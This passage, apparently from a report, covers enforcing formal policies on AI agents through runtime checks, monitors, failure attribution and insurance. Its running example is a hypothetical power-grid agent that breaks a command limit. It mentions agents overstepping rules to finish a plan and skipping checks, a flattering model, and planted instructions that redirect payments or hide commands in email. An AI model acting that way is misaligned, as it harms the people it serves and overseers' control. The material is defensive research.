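Mistakes in policies that still compile are more dangerous. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that models turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse and dropped qualifiers such as "for their team". The same mistake in Rule 1 would accept approval from anyone whose job title is engineer. Models also tended to write prohibitions by setting the default to "refuse" without adding a rule that forbids the action, so a permit elsewhere could allow it. Of the eight prohibitions that both methods attempted, the single prompt produced an active ban for three and the longer process for seven.

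*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports results for translating 714 sentences into access control policies. Depending on the set-up, between 30 and 64 percent of the translations matched the reference answer exactly, but 95.7 percent were faithful to the meaning of the sentence. The figures differ because one rule can have several correct forms. The paper also reports that an earlier project's five automatic tests caught only 9.2 percent of the errors deliberately planted in correct policies. In the new method, the model fills in a fixed template, and an ordinary program builds the policy from it.

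Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when software enforces machine-written rules literally. They found structural defects in 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13 percent of those for the retail policy. One clause required the agent to authenticate a customer before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Most such defects could be detected by comparing the rule with the list of tools and their inputs. Others appeared only when the researchers replayed the rules over old transcripts, where one test rule would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls in successful conversations.

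Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, had models translate an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into Cedar, and compared the result with hand-written guards that covered only 23 of those rules. Even in runs that the hand-written guards had already made safe by the guards' own measure, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 that tried to write a record. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage, but an over-strict translation would produce the same result, and they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job.

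A company that uses a model for the translation should therefore have somebody who knows the operation read every rule. It should then run the rules on past traces to see what legitimate work they would have stopped, and plant some violations to see whether the rules catch them. The translation costs far less than this review. An earlier method that used an outside service cost $11 to $47 per thousand sentences, according to the paper on access control.

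### Four kinds of check

A formal rule can be checked at different points, and some questions can't be written as formal rules. The table compares four kinds of check, with examples from the Monday night.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission test before a tool call | A command that cuts a hospital line without approval | Limits that depend on earlier actions; a permitted command to the wrong switch | Microseconds, before the action | Writing rules and supplying facts; some legitimate work blocked |
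| Rule over a sequence of actions | The fourth command in an hour; a step out of order | Harm from a sequence that keeps every rule | Microseconds if the history is at hand | Keeping a complete, current history |
| Test of the final state | Customers without power who should have it | A skipped step that happened to do no harm | Only once there is a result, which may be after the harm | Reliable readings and a definition of a good result |
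| Judgement by a second model or a person | Poor choices and breaches of vague rules | Unpredictable, because judges disagree | Often seconds for a model, longer for a person | A model call or staff time for each case |

### What checks before the action achieve

Yu and colleagues put their compiled rules between the agent and its tools. Tool calls that broke the encoded clauses fell from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116 on the airline tasks, and from 188 of 611 to 40 of 582 on the retail tasks. Each decision took microseconds and needed no call to a language model. The agent completed at least as many tasks as before.

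Blocking a bad action can help an agent finish its task, because an error in the database may make the rest impossible. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) applies this argument to small Python tests that run on a call's inputs and the current state of the database. Yu and colleagues report that four such tests raised a small OpenAI model's first-try success on the airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent.

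Sankar and colleagues tested five smaller Qwen models on the second version of tau-bench. Without a checker, the agents executed at least 33 calls that violated the formal rules, and with one they executed none. This is partly a result of the method, because the same rules were used to block calls and to count violations. A separate model acting as judge, which could also consider parts of the policy that had not been formalised, flagged 9.7 percent of conversations without the checker and 5.6 percent with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the checker simply refused a call, and to 70.9 percent when it also told the agent which rule had failed. The drop to 70.9 percent was not statistically significant.

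Default-deny interferes much more with ordinary work when nobody is there to grant permission. In another test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read but not to write, and attacked them with malicious instructions. The restriction reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because many of those tasks required writing.

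A rule's effectiveness also depends on who writes it and from what source. Progent, another research system, checks each call against fixed rules on tool names and inputs, and in its automatic mode a model writes new rules for each request. Yu and colleagues reran it on 16 banking tasks in which planted instructions tried to redirect payments. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, and their own system, with rules compiled from the bank's policy document, cut it to zero. Twelve of Progent's sixteen failures came from two requests, such as paying a bill "like last month", that never named the recipient's account, so the rule made from the request could not specify it. Both systems also blocked some legitimate work, with success on attack-free tasks falling from 79.2 percent with no defence to 62.5 percent with Progent and 70.8 percent with the compiled rules. The test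 was small and run by the developers of the competing system, and Progent's own developers report better results, but the explanation for the failures is convincing.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a packaged product that stores each decision with the rules that matched it and any approvals. Its incident workflow calls for a response within four hours when an agent bypasses a rule, and within a week when a rule is misconfigured but no user has been harmed. A week seems too long if the misconfigured rule is the one protecting hospitals.

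The same rules can run on stored traces after the event, which helps with investigations and with testing new rules, but each tool call has to be matched to its own result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) found that most of the tau-bench transcripts it examined reused the identifiers that link a tool call to its result. An earlier rule-based program relied on those identifiers and so paired some completed actions with the results of unrelated ones. This is a reason for the electricity company to make every correlation identifier unique, since an auditor who pairs the 02:10 command with the wrong reply could conclude that the command never ran.

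### Testing the final state

A test of the final state ignores how the agent got there. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, the agent had to add three interviews to a calendar that already held 283 events, and the test required exactly 286 events at the end. The test fails if the agent deletes an event by mistake or adds one without being asked, and the test's writer doesn't have to foresee how that might happen.

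After each switching command, the electricity company could compare the lines that have lost power with those due to lose it under the maintenance plan. The plan is very unlikely to have included an outage for 14,000 customers on the Monday night, so the check would have failed as soon as the network's readings arrived. It would also have failed after the third command to the wrong switch, which Rule 2 permits.

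An agent can pass a final-state test by luck. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that earned full marks for the final database and for what it told the customer, even though it skipped a planned check. It was supposed to look up the reservation again after cancelling it, to confirm that the change went through. The cancellation succeeded that time, but cancellations can fail silently. Similarly, an electricity distributor's agent that never confirms whether a switch has moved will pass final-state tests until a switch jams.

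### Asking a second model or a person

Some questions need judgement, such as whether shifting load to an old line at 2 a.m. was sensible. People often use a second model to answer them, but the evidence that this works for policy compliance is poor. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators on tau-bench conversations. Their agreement scores on whether the agent had complied with policy ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that an evaluator would have scored by always answering "compliant". Giving the strongest model the policy document lowered its score to 0.460.

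Human annotators did not do much better, agreeing with each other on 65 to 74 percent of cases. Their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a test on individual events, and keeping the clauses that need interpretation separate.

Model judges also take time. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes a record. This check made the average run 74 percent longer and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations.

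One compromise is to ask the model a narrower question. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to label specific features of a call, such as whether an input came from the user or from an untrusted email, and leaves the decision to fixed rules. *Think Before You Act* combines tests on facts with a model that picks from fixed answers, and uses a probability threshold to decide how to act on the model's answer. A wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision, but an auditor can find and correct it more easily than an error in a paragraph of reasoning.

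For the distributor, a person may be a better choice than either, because Rule 2 limits the agent to three switching commands an hour. Nobody could review everything the agent does, but an engineer could review the switching commands, which come to only about 72 a day. At thirty seconds each, that takes 36 minutes, spread over a day in a control room that already has staff at night. The engineer can spot a wrong switch in thirty seconds only if the screen shows which lines will go dead.

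### Vague and conflicting rules

Rule 2's limit of "three switching commands an hour" has two readings. If an hour means a clock hour, the agent complied, because it sent three commands between 01:00 and 02:00 and one after 02:00. If it means any period of 60 minutes, the agent broke the rule by sending four. The invented company means the second, and its written rule should include the words "in any 60 minutes", because the clock-hour version would allow three commands at 01:59 and three more at 02:00.

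Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 places in two tau-bench policies where a competent person could defend more than one action. One clause in the airline policy forbids changing flights on the cheapest tickets, while another lets any traveller upgrade their cabin. The policy does not specify whether an agent may upgrade one of these tickets and then change the flight. Across three models, agents passed 37 percent of runs on the seven airline tasks with such gaps and 51 percent on the rest. Seven tasks is a small sample, and they may be harder than the others. However, Cao points out that the strongest model had the largest drop in pass rate on them, which would be unexpected if difficulty were the only cause.

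When the benchmark's maintainers revised these tasks, they allowed the upgrade trick in one and refused it in another, without changing the policy. A company that settles disputes case by case will also make inconsistent decisions under the same policy. It should amend the rule and record which version was in force, because *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists an unclear governing version among the ways that automated workflows fail.

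The retail policy had gaps too, but no agent could exploit them. Once an agent modified an order, the order left the "pending" status and the software rejected any further change. The electricity company could copy this by having the network control system itself reject a fourth command from the agent's account in any 60 minutes. The limit would then hold even if the checker failed or somebody bypassed it.

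Rules can also conflict with each other or with common sense. Suppose the agent detects its mistake at 02:11 and tries to close switch 27 again to restore power. Rule 2 forbids this because it would be another switching command. Letting the engineer on duty lift the limit for one command is safer than automatically exempting commands that restore power, because closing a switch can send current into a line where a crew is working.

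In the scheme of Sankar and colleagues, a prohibition always overrides a permission. That is a reasonable default for refunds and bookings, where a refused action can usually wait. On a power network, inaction can also hurt people, for instance when a live cable has fallen in the street outside a hospital and Rule 1 blocks the command that would cut its power. The system should therefore send any blocked switching command to an engineer at once for a decision, not just log it.

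### Actions that comply singly and break a rule together

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks a rule. In its simplest example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. If no check tracks the running total, making the individual checks more accurate won't help.

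They distinguish four patterns, mostly with examples from insurance underwriting, and each needs a different repair.

| Pattern | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the total | Three $90 purchases against a $250 daily limit | Add a check on the running total |
| The check runs too early | A file shows $210,000 of past losses and passes a $250,000 limit; a further $75,000 claim arrives later | Repeat the check just before the final commitment |
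| Several steps each shrink a count | Four exceptions become one through separate judgement calls, so the file never reaches a senior reviewer who must see three or more | Recount from the original records |
| Summaries lose facts | A loss "under investigation" becomes just a loss, and the reviewer approves | Go back to the original submission |

The examples are constructed, and Kurady and colleagues, most of whom work at the company RunCtrl, did not measure how often such cases occur. The logic still holds, and a power network can illustrate the second pattern. Suppose a hospital has two supply lines, and the agent plans to open a switch on each for maintenance. A checker that tests both commands when the agent makes the plan finds that neither would cut off the hospital, because the other line is still live. But after the first command runs, the second would cut off the hospital's power.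 The checker therefore has to test each command against the state of the network when the command is sent.

Approvals go out of date in the same way. In the underwriting case in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, a junior underwriter approves an insurance policy, but the exposure of $8.2 million requires a senior one. An ordinary check finds an approval on file and a valid tool call, and would let the agent issue the policy. The paper proposes testing the approver's authority and the current facts again just before the agent acts. (The terms of the electricity company's own insurance contract can be written as rules too, but they mostly govern whether the insurer pays.)

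Dividing work between agents creates another gap. If the distributor ran two switching agents, each could send three commands in an hour and comply with Rule 2 as written, but the network would receive six. The rule should probably count commands from all the company's agents together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system whose rules can follow chains of events from one agent to another, which helps when one agent's action depends on what another agent did.

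### Permitted actions with bad outcomes

Even a complete set of well-written rules does not prevent all harm. In the banking test by Yu and colleagues, the compiled rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the planted payment to someone the customer had paid before. The bank's policy allowed payments to known recipients, so the payment broke no rule even though the money went to the wrong person.

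An organisation needs outcome rules for such cases, which describe results that it won't accept whatever the agent did. The distributor could add this one as Rule 3:

```
after each switching command:
    unexpected = customers without power
                 who are not in the maintenance plan
    if count(unexpected) > 100: alert the engineer on duty
```

The threshold of 100 is invented, and setting it too low would give the control room too many false alarms. The rule works without identifying what went wrong. It would fire on the fourth command, on a permitted third command to the wrong switch, and on a harmless command if a storm happened to bring down a line a few seconds later. It detects only that something bad happened soon after an agent's action, so somebody then has to find out whether the action caused it.

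Outcome rules apply only after the harm has occurred, so the company should also ask whether a new rule on actions could prevent the next case. For the wrong-switch variant, a natural rule would require each command to match a switch listed in that night's maintenance plan. Before adopting it, the company can test it on the last few months of traces, as Yu and colleagues did with their transcripts. If the rule would have stopped the wrong command but also 40 percent of the legitimate ones, because crews often change plans by phone, the company needs to make sure the plan is kept up to date before it enforces the rule.

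## Tracing an outcome to an agent, a cause and a responsible party

An outcome rule such as Rule 3 would alert the control room soon after 02:10 that thousands of customers had unexpectedly lost power. Someone then has to answer three questions: which agent and which of its steps caused the outage, why the agent took that step, and who is responsible for the outage. The electricity company might be sure within an hour that opening switch 27 cut the power, but it might need a week to learn why the agent sent the command, and might then argue with the software company for months about who should pay. Each answer needs its own evidence and stated confidence.

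### Linking the command to the outage

The agent's log ends with the control system accepting the command at 02:10:08, so the company needs other evidence of whether the command caused the outage. If the network's sensors show the lines dead at 02:09:50, something else cut them. If the lines died at 02:10:09, the company can run its network model with switch 27 open and again with it closed. The command explains only a small part of the outage if the model predicts that opening the switch cuts off 900 customers, and a crew should then look for a failed component. If the model predicts all 14,000, the company has good reason to attribute the outage to the command.

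A counterfactual test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers use this idea to find which of an agent's earlier steps led to a bad one, but an agent is much harder to rerun than a network model.

### Explaining why the agent did it

Ezell and colleagues adapted their method from accident investigation. One classification used in aviation has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that preceded the unsafe act, and the act itself. For AI agents, they sort causes into three groups:

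- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. They include the task definition, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

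System and contextual factors come earlier in the chain of causes than cognitive errors, which come closest to the incident. The company can draw possible explanations for the fourth command from each group and test them against its records.

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The code that assembles the agent's input dropped the 01:22 command, so the model saw only two earlier ones | Stored context, scaffolding logs, change log |
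| System: instructions | The standing instructions give the limit as three commands per clock hour | The instructions in force that night |
| Contextual: task | The maintenance plan needed four switching operations before 02:30 | The plan and the engineer's messages |
| Contextual: tool | The control system reported an old position for a switch, so the agent tried another route | Tool results compared with the control system's log |
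| Contextual: information | A note wrongly listed the lines behind switch 27 as fed from elsewhere | Memory reads and the note's history |
| Cognitive: observation | All three earlier commands were in the context, but the agent overlooked one | Stored context compared with the reasoning text |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent counted correctly and sent the command anyway to finish the plan | Reasoning text |
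| Cognitive: execution | The plan named switch 72 and the agent sent 27 | The plan compared with the tool call |

The stored context is a good place to start because it can rule out several explanations. If it contains all three earlier commands, the scaffolding did not drop any of them. More than one explanation can be true. For example, a false note could have led the agent to choose switch 27, and a badly worded limit could have let it send the command.

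Knowing that an agent made a cognitive error is rarely enough to choose a fix. Ezell and colleagues suggest that in EchoLeak, Copilot may have either mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Separating email text more clearly from user requests would address the first possibility, but it might not help if the model knew the commands were malicious.

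System factors can be unclear even to the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem together.

The three groups also lack a separate category for the deployer's management, which the aviation scheme covers under organisational influences and supervision. If the electricity company let its agent send commands with no program counting them, the explanation should include that decision. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a contextual factor, which partly covers this, but an investigator who looks only at the agent and its inputs could miss who gave it that access.

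### Asking a model to find the step

At its average rate, the hypothetical agent takes about 1,800 actions between midnight and 02:10, too many for an engineer to read that night. Researchers have tested whether a language model can instead read a failed run and name the agent and step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution.

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first methods found the decisive step in 25.5 percent of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent on the other.

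Later methods improved on those scores. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained to trace errors outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure backwards through the steps that passed information on, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It reports step accuracies 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points above the previous best on the two parts. Its final stage uses a model to predict whether correcting a step would have rescued the run, without rerunning it to check.

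Investigators inside an organisation should have more to work with than the Who&When logs, which contain only the agents' outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures without the agents' inputs. On their own benchmark of 220 failures with full traces, the best method that only read the trace named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. When they withheld the inputs and general information about the system, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 percent. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. They tested older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

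Some high scores also come from shortcuts. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right on 67 to 96 percent of their failures. Most of those failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing. An omission has no step that made the goal unreachable, so by convention the decisive step is labeled as the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published systems still beat the simple rules on other sets of failures.

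Benchmarks built from deliberate errors have a related weakness, because injecting an error can leave marks that reveal the faulty step. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the faulty step is known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step without seeing the earlier ones. On 311 runs of a text-game agent, it found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the whole run and scored 56 to 59 percent.

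Models trained on those labels scored almost 100 percent but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. In another benchmark, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3 percent overall, but on failures the agents made on their own, the classifier scored 20.0 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5 percent. A company buying an attribution tool should ask for the tool's results on such failures, preferably from an agent like its own.

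Even experts often disagree about which steps in a run were at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts marked every faulty step in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60 percent of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a good run would look like. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. The researchers conclude that one failure can have several valid attributions, and that models sampled repeatedly recover many of the experts' different answers.

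The electricity company could use such a tool to produce a shortlist of steps before the switch opened for an engineer to examine. Its logs already show which command opened switch 27, but Shah (2026) argues in *Causal Agent Replay* that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. The agent might have chosen switch 27 at 01:15, when it read a note and drew up its plan.

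### Replaying the run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause by restoring the situation just before a step, changing that step and letting the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used it to score 13 recent models on 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent finish the task five times. It also repeated the agent's own action at that point and let it finish five times, as a control. The score is the difference:

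```
causal repair = success rate with the replacement action
                − success rate with the original action
```

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email, which gives a causal repair of 80 points. Two other models proposed looking up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five continuations, compared with none in the control, for a score of 60 points. Replay therefore confirmed two different steps for the same failure. A diagnosis that changed a refund at step 42 scored minus 60 points because the agent succeeded more often without that change.

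The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points. No two of the 13 models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model solved.

The control is necessary because language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who changed a step, reran once and saw a success could easily credit the change with a recovery that would have happened anyway. The diagnosis can also vary between runs, as GPT-6 Luna, asked twice about the same 62 failures, named the same step both times in 74 percent of them.

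Other researchers handle randomness in similar ways. Shah reruns the agent many times after each change and compares the spread of outcomes. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes replacing a step with several corrected versions and rerunning everything after it. According to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. It describes a narrower test that holds the earlier steps fixed, edits only what the model sees at one decision, and samples that decision repeatedly with and without the edit.

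Replay also depends on restoring the original state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The copies always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would have hidden the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

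The consequences in that test were mild, because the final result was the same in every case and a fixed program had replaced the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp still seem right to recommend that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history run the counterfactual and report how closely the replay matched an unedited run. Real systems often don't replay exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 coding-agent runs did, and that the others printed values, such as random tokens, that changed each time.

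The electricity company can't cut off 14,000 customers again to see what happens, but it can replay the decision with switching commands going to a simulator. It would give the same model version the context stored for 02:10 and sample its next action 20 times, then remove the suspect maintenance note and sample 20 more. These figures are invented:

| | With the note | Without the note | Difference |
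|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Opens switch 27 in 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 65 points |
| Weak evidence | Opens switch 27 in 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 10 points |

With 20 samples on each side, the typical error in the weaker comparison is about 14 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. The stronger result would be good evidence that the note influenced the decision, but it wouldn't show who wrote the note or why nobody corrected it.

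### When no single agent caused the harm

These methods mostly assume that one changed step would have prevented the failure. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents makes the same assumption by focusing on one system and one event. They object that some serious harm comes from systems reacting to each other or from many small events. Their examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to each other without explicit coordination, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems cut nearly a trillion dollars from share values within minutes. They also cite a cyberattack reported by Anthropic, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless.

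Several of these examples involve older kinds of software than today's agents, and the article doesn't propose a test for deciding which systems contributed. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a power line can carry 10 megawatts and already carries 6. The electricity company's agent moves 3 megawatts onto it, and at the same moment a charging company's agent adds another 3 by starting to charge vehicles. The line now has to carry 12 megawatts and shuts down. If either agent had not acted, the load would have been 9 megawatts and the line would have held. Each agent was necessary for the outage, although each company can truthfully say that its agent alone would have done no harm.

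With a third agent that also adds 3 megawatts, the load is 15 megawatts. Removing any one agent still leaves 12, so none of them counts as a cause of the outage under a test that changes one agent at a time.

Shah addresses interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For the line, the method adds the agents in every possible order and identifies which one pushes the load over the limit. With three identical agents, the one that does so is always the second, and each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each receives a third of the responsibility. Shah checked the method only on artificial models with known answers, where it gave two interacting steps nearly equal shares. To calculate these shares in a real network, the company would also need the other companies' records.

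A reporting rule doesn't need to establish exactly how much each system contributed to a harm. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise explicitly that harm can arise from interaction between AI systems and can accumulate over repeated occurrences. A workable rule could require an organisation to report when its AI system probably contributed to a listed harm, whether alone, together with other systems or through a series of actions, even if no single change to that system would have prevented the harm.

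"Contributed" needs a limit, or every company with equipment on the line would have to report. One possible test is whether the system belongs to a group whose joint absence would have prevented the harm, where every member's absence is needed. In the three-agent example, removing any two agents brings the load down to 9 megawatts, so all three count as contributors. A fourth agent that added 0.1 megawatts would not count, because removing two of the others would prevent the outage whether or not the fourth was there. The rule would produce several reports on the same outage, but a shared incident number would let an authority combine them.

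The same test works when harm builds up over many decisions by one agent. Suppose the agent postpones cutting back a tree by one week, thirty times in a row, because more urgent jobs keep appearing, and a branch then brings down the line. No single postponement explains the outage, so the company should treat the thirty decisions as one cause and ask what would have happened if the agent had followed the original schedule.

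### Who answers for it

Attribution benchmarks don't address which party is responsible for an outcome, because the "responsible agent" in them is a component of a system. An agent can't repair itself, pay for damage or sign a report. The finding that "the agent overlooked a command" therefore doesn't identify a responsible party, and the investigator still has to ask who controlled the conditions behind the error.

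System factors usually trace back to the software company, which wrote the scaffolding and standing instructions and chose the model, though a fault in the model may lead further back, to the firm that made it. Contextual factors more often trace back to the electricity company, which supplied the tools, the maintenance notes and the task. But the electricity company might have edited the standing instructions, or the software company might host the memory and have failed to protect it from an attacker.

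The definition of the decisive step can also change which component is found at fault. Suppose the electricity company's checking program should have counted the commands and failed to. Under the Who&When definition, the failure belongs to the software company's agent, because a different fourth command would have prevented the outage. Chen and colleagues instead assign a failure to the point where recovery stopped being possible, so if a later component is supposed to catch an error and misses it, they attribute the failure to that component. Their definition could therefore assign this failure to the checking program.

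The company should record both findings because both are useful. An organisation can name more than one responsible party and state what each must explain or repair. Legal liability is a separate matter that depends on contracts and the law. If a company treats its first technical finding as a decision on liability, the finding may be harder to correct.

### Writing the attribution event

The record should keep the three questions separate and show how the answers changed. The invented example below shows how the record's first two versions might look if the investigation found that a false note had misled the agent.

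| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of finding | Monday 02:45 | Thursday 16:00 |
| Author | Engineer on duty | Head of the investigation, with comments from the software company |
| Outcome | 14,000 customers without power since 02:10 | 14,000 customers without power for three hours; loss of 1.9 million euros |
| Agent and step | switching-agent 3.2, command sw-0210, open switch 27 | The same |
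| Confidence in that link | Probable | Confirmed |
| Evidence for it | Control system log; sensors show the lines dead one second after the command | Also a network simulation that reproduces the outage; crews found no failed component |
| Cause | Unknown | Note version 58 wrongly listed the lines as fed from elsewhere; no program enforced Rule 2 before the command left |
| Confidence in the cause | None stated | Probable |
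| Evidence for it | None yet | Note history; replayed decisions, 16 of 20 with the note and 3 of 20 without |
| Responsible party | Not yet decided | Electricity company, for the note and the missing check |
| Open questions | Why did the agent send the command? | Should the software company have made the agent check live readings before relying on a note? |

The confidence words need fixed meanings. "Possible" could mean that an explanation fits the trace, "probable" that independent sources also support it, and "confirmed" that a counterfactual test with a control supports it and no serious alternative remains. The cause in version 2 is only probable because nobody has tested whether the previous scaffolding would have behaved differently. These words also matter outside the company because the EU AI Act can require a report when there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

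Agreement between reviewers can help set the level. The consensus rate, as In and colleagues use the term, is the share of reviewers who mark a step as faulty, so two reviewers out of three give 67 percent. But a popular answer can be a poor guide to repair. In experiments by Canale and Soulis, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models preferred, yet it ranked only eighth at repairing failures. The record should therefore show the consensus rate alongside any replay result, and keep dissenting explanations that nobody has ruled out.

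If a model wrote the finding, the author field should give the model's exact version, the prompt, the number of samples and the person who approved the result. A single sample is too unstable to rely on alone. A provider or deployer with an interest in the result can also be an author, and often has the best evidence, but the record should state that interest and leave room for the other party's objections.

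Version 1 should stay unedited as the investigation continues. Version 2 should be a new entry that names version 1 and explains what changed, and both should go into the hash chain that protects the agent's log. The company can then prove what it knew at 02:45 if someone later asks why it acted as it did. The record should also list who received each version, so the company can send them the correction.

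## Checking an outcome against an insurance contract

By Thursday afternoon, the electricity company's attribution record links the outage to its agent and lists a false maintenance note and a missing check on Rule 2 as the probable cause. The company wants to know how much of its 1.9 million euro loss the insurer will pay. An insurer may owe money for an outage even if the agent kept every rule, or owe nothing even if it broke several, so the breach of Rule 2 doesn't settle the question.

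### The order of the tests

A checker can go through an insurance contract in a fixed order, since a failure at one step usually makes the later steps irrelevant. Suppose the company's contract has these invented terms, which apply to the company's own losses and not to claims others bring against it.

| Part of the contract | Invented term | Monday night |
|---|---|---|
| Insured party | The electricity company | Met |
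| Covered event | An unplanned loss of supply that results from an error in software controlling the network | Met if the command caused the outage |
| Period | Events that begin in the current calendar year | Met |
| Exclusions | War; defects in an AI model that another firm supplies | Neither applies, unless the insurer blames the model |
| Conditions | Pay the premium, answer the insurer's questions truthfully, keep the agent's logs, give notice in time | Depends on the company's records |
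| Deductible, retained share and limit | The company bears the first 250,000 euros and 10 percent of the rest; the insurer's limit is 5 million | The insurer pays 1.485 million |

Covered events and exclusions need separate tests partly because different parties have to prove them. In many legal systems, the policyholder (the organisation that bought the contract) must show that its loss is of a kind the contract covers, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. Inconclusive evidence about the model therefore usually favours the electricity company.

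A claim that passes every earlier test can still fail because of the policy's conditions. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that insurers ask applicants who will check an AI system's output and what qualifications those people have. If the electricity company answered such a question by saying that a program enforces its three-command limit, its own attribution record now shows that the answer was wrong. Depending on the contract and the national law, the insurer might reduce or refuse payment. The operational rules are therefore part of the insurance check if the company described them to the insurer when it bought the cover.

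If the claim survives, the rest is arithmetic:

```
payment = 0.9 × min(max(1,900,000 − 250,000, 0), 5,000,000)
        = 0.9 × 1,650,000
        = 1,485,000 euros
```

The "max" stops the payment from going below zero when a loss is smaller than the deductible, and the "min" applies the limit. The company bears the remaining 415,000 euros. Taking off the 10 percent before or after applying the limit makes no difference here, but it would for a larger loss. For a loss of 8 million euros, the insurer pays 4.5 million if the 10 percent comes off after the limit, as in this formula, and 5 million if it comes off before. A program has to follow the order the contract specifies.

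The number of events can matter more than any of these figures. Suppose the false note had led to ten outages in a month, each costing 200,000 euros. If each outage is its own event, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the ten count as one event because they share a cause, the loss is 2 million euros and the insurer pays 1.575 million. Aggregation clauses in the contract state when related losses count as one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes these clauses as a notorious source of disputes, and mentions the billions of dollars that depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The usual tests are closeness in time and closeness in place, which are hard to apply to software. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI contracts name the unifying factor, for example by stating whether similar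 errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

### Contracts that don't mention AI

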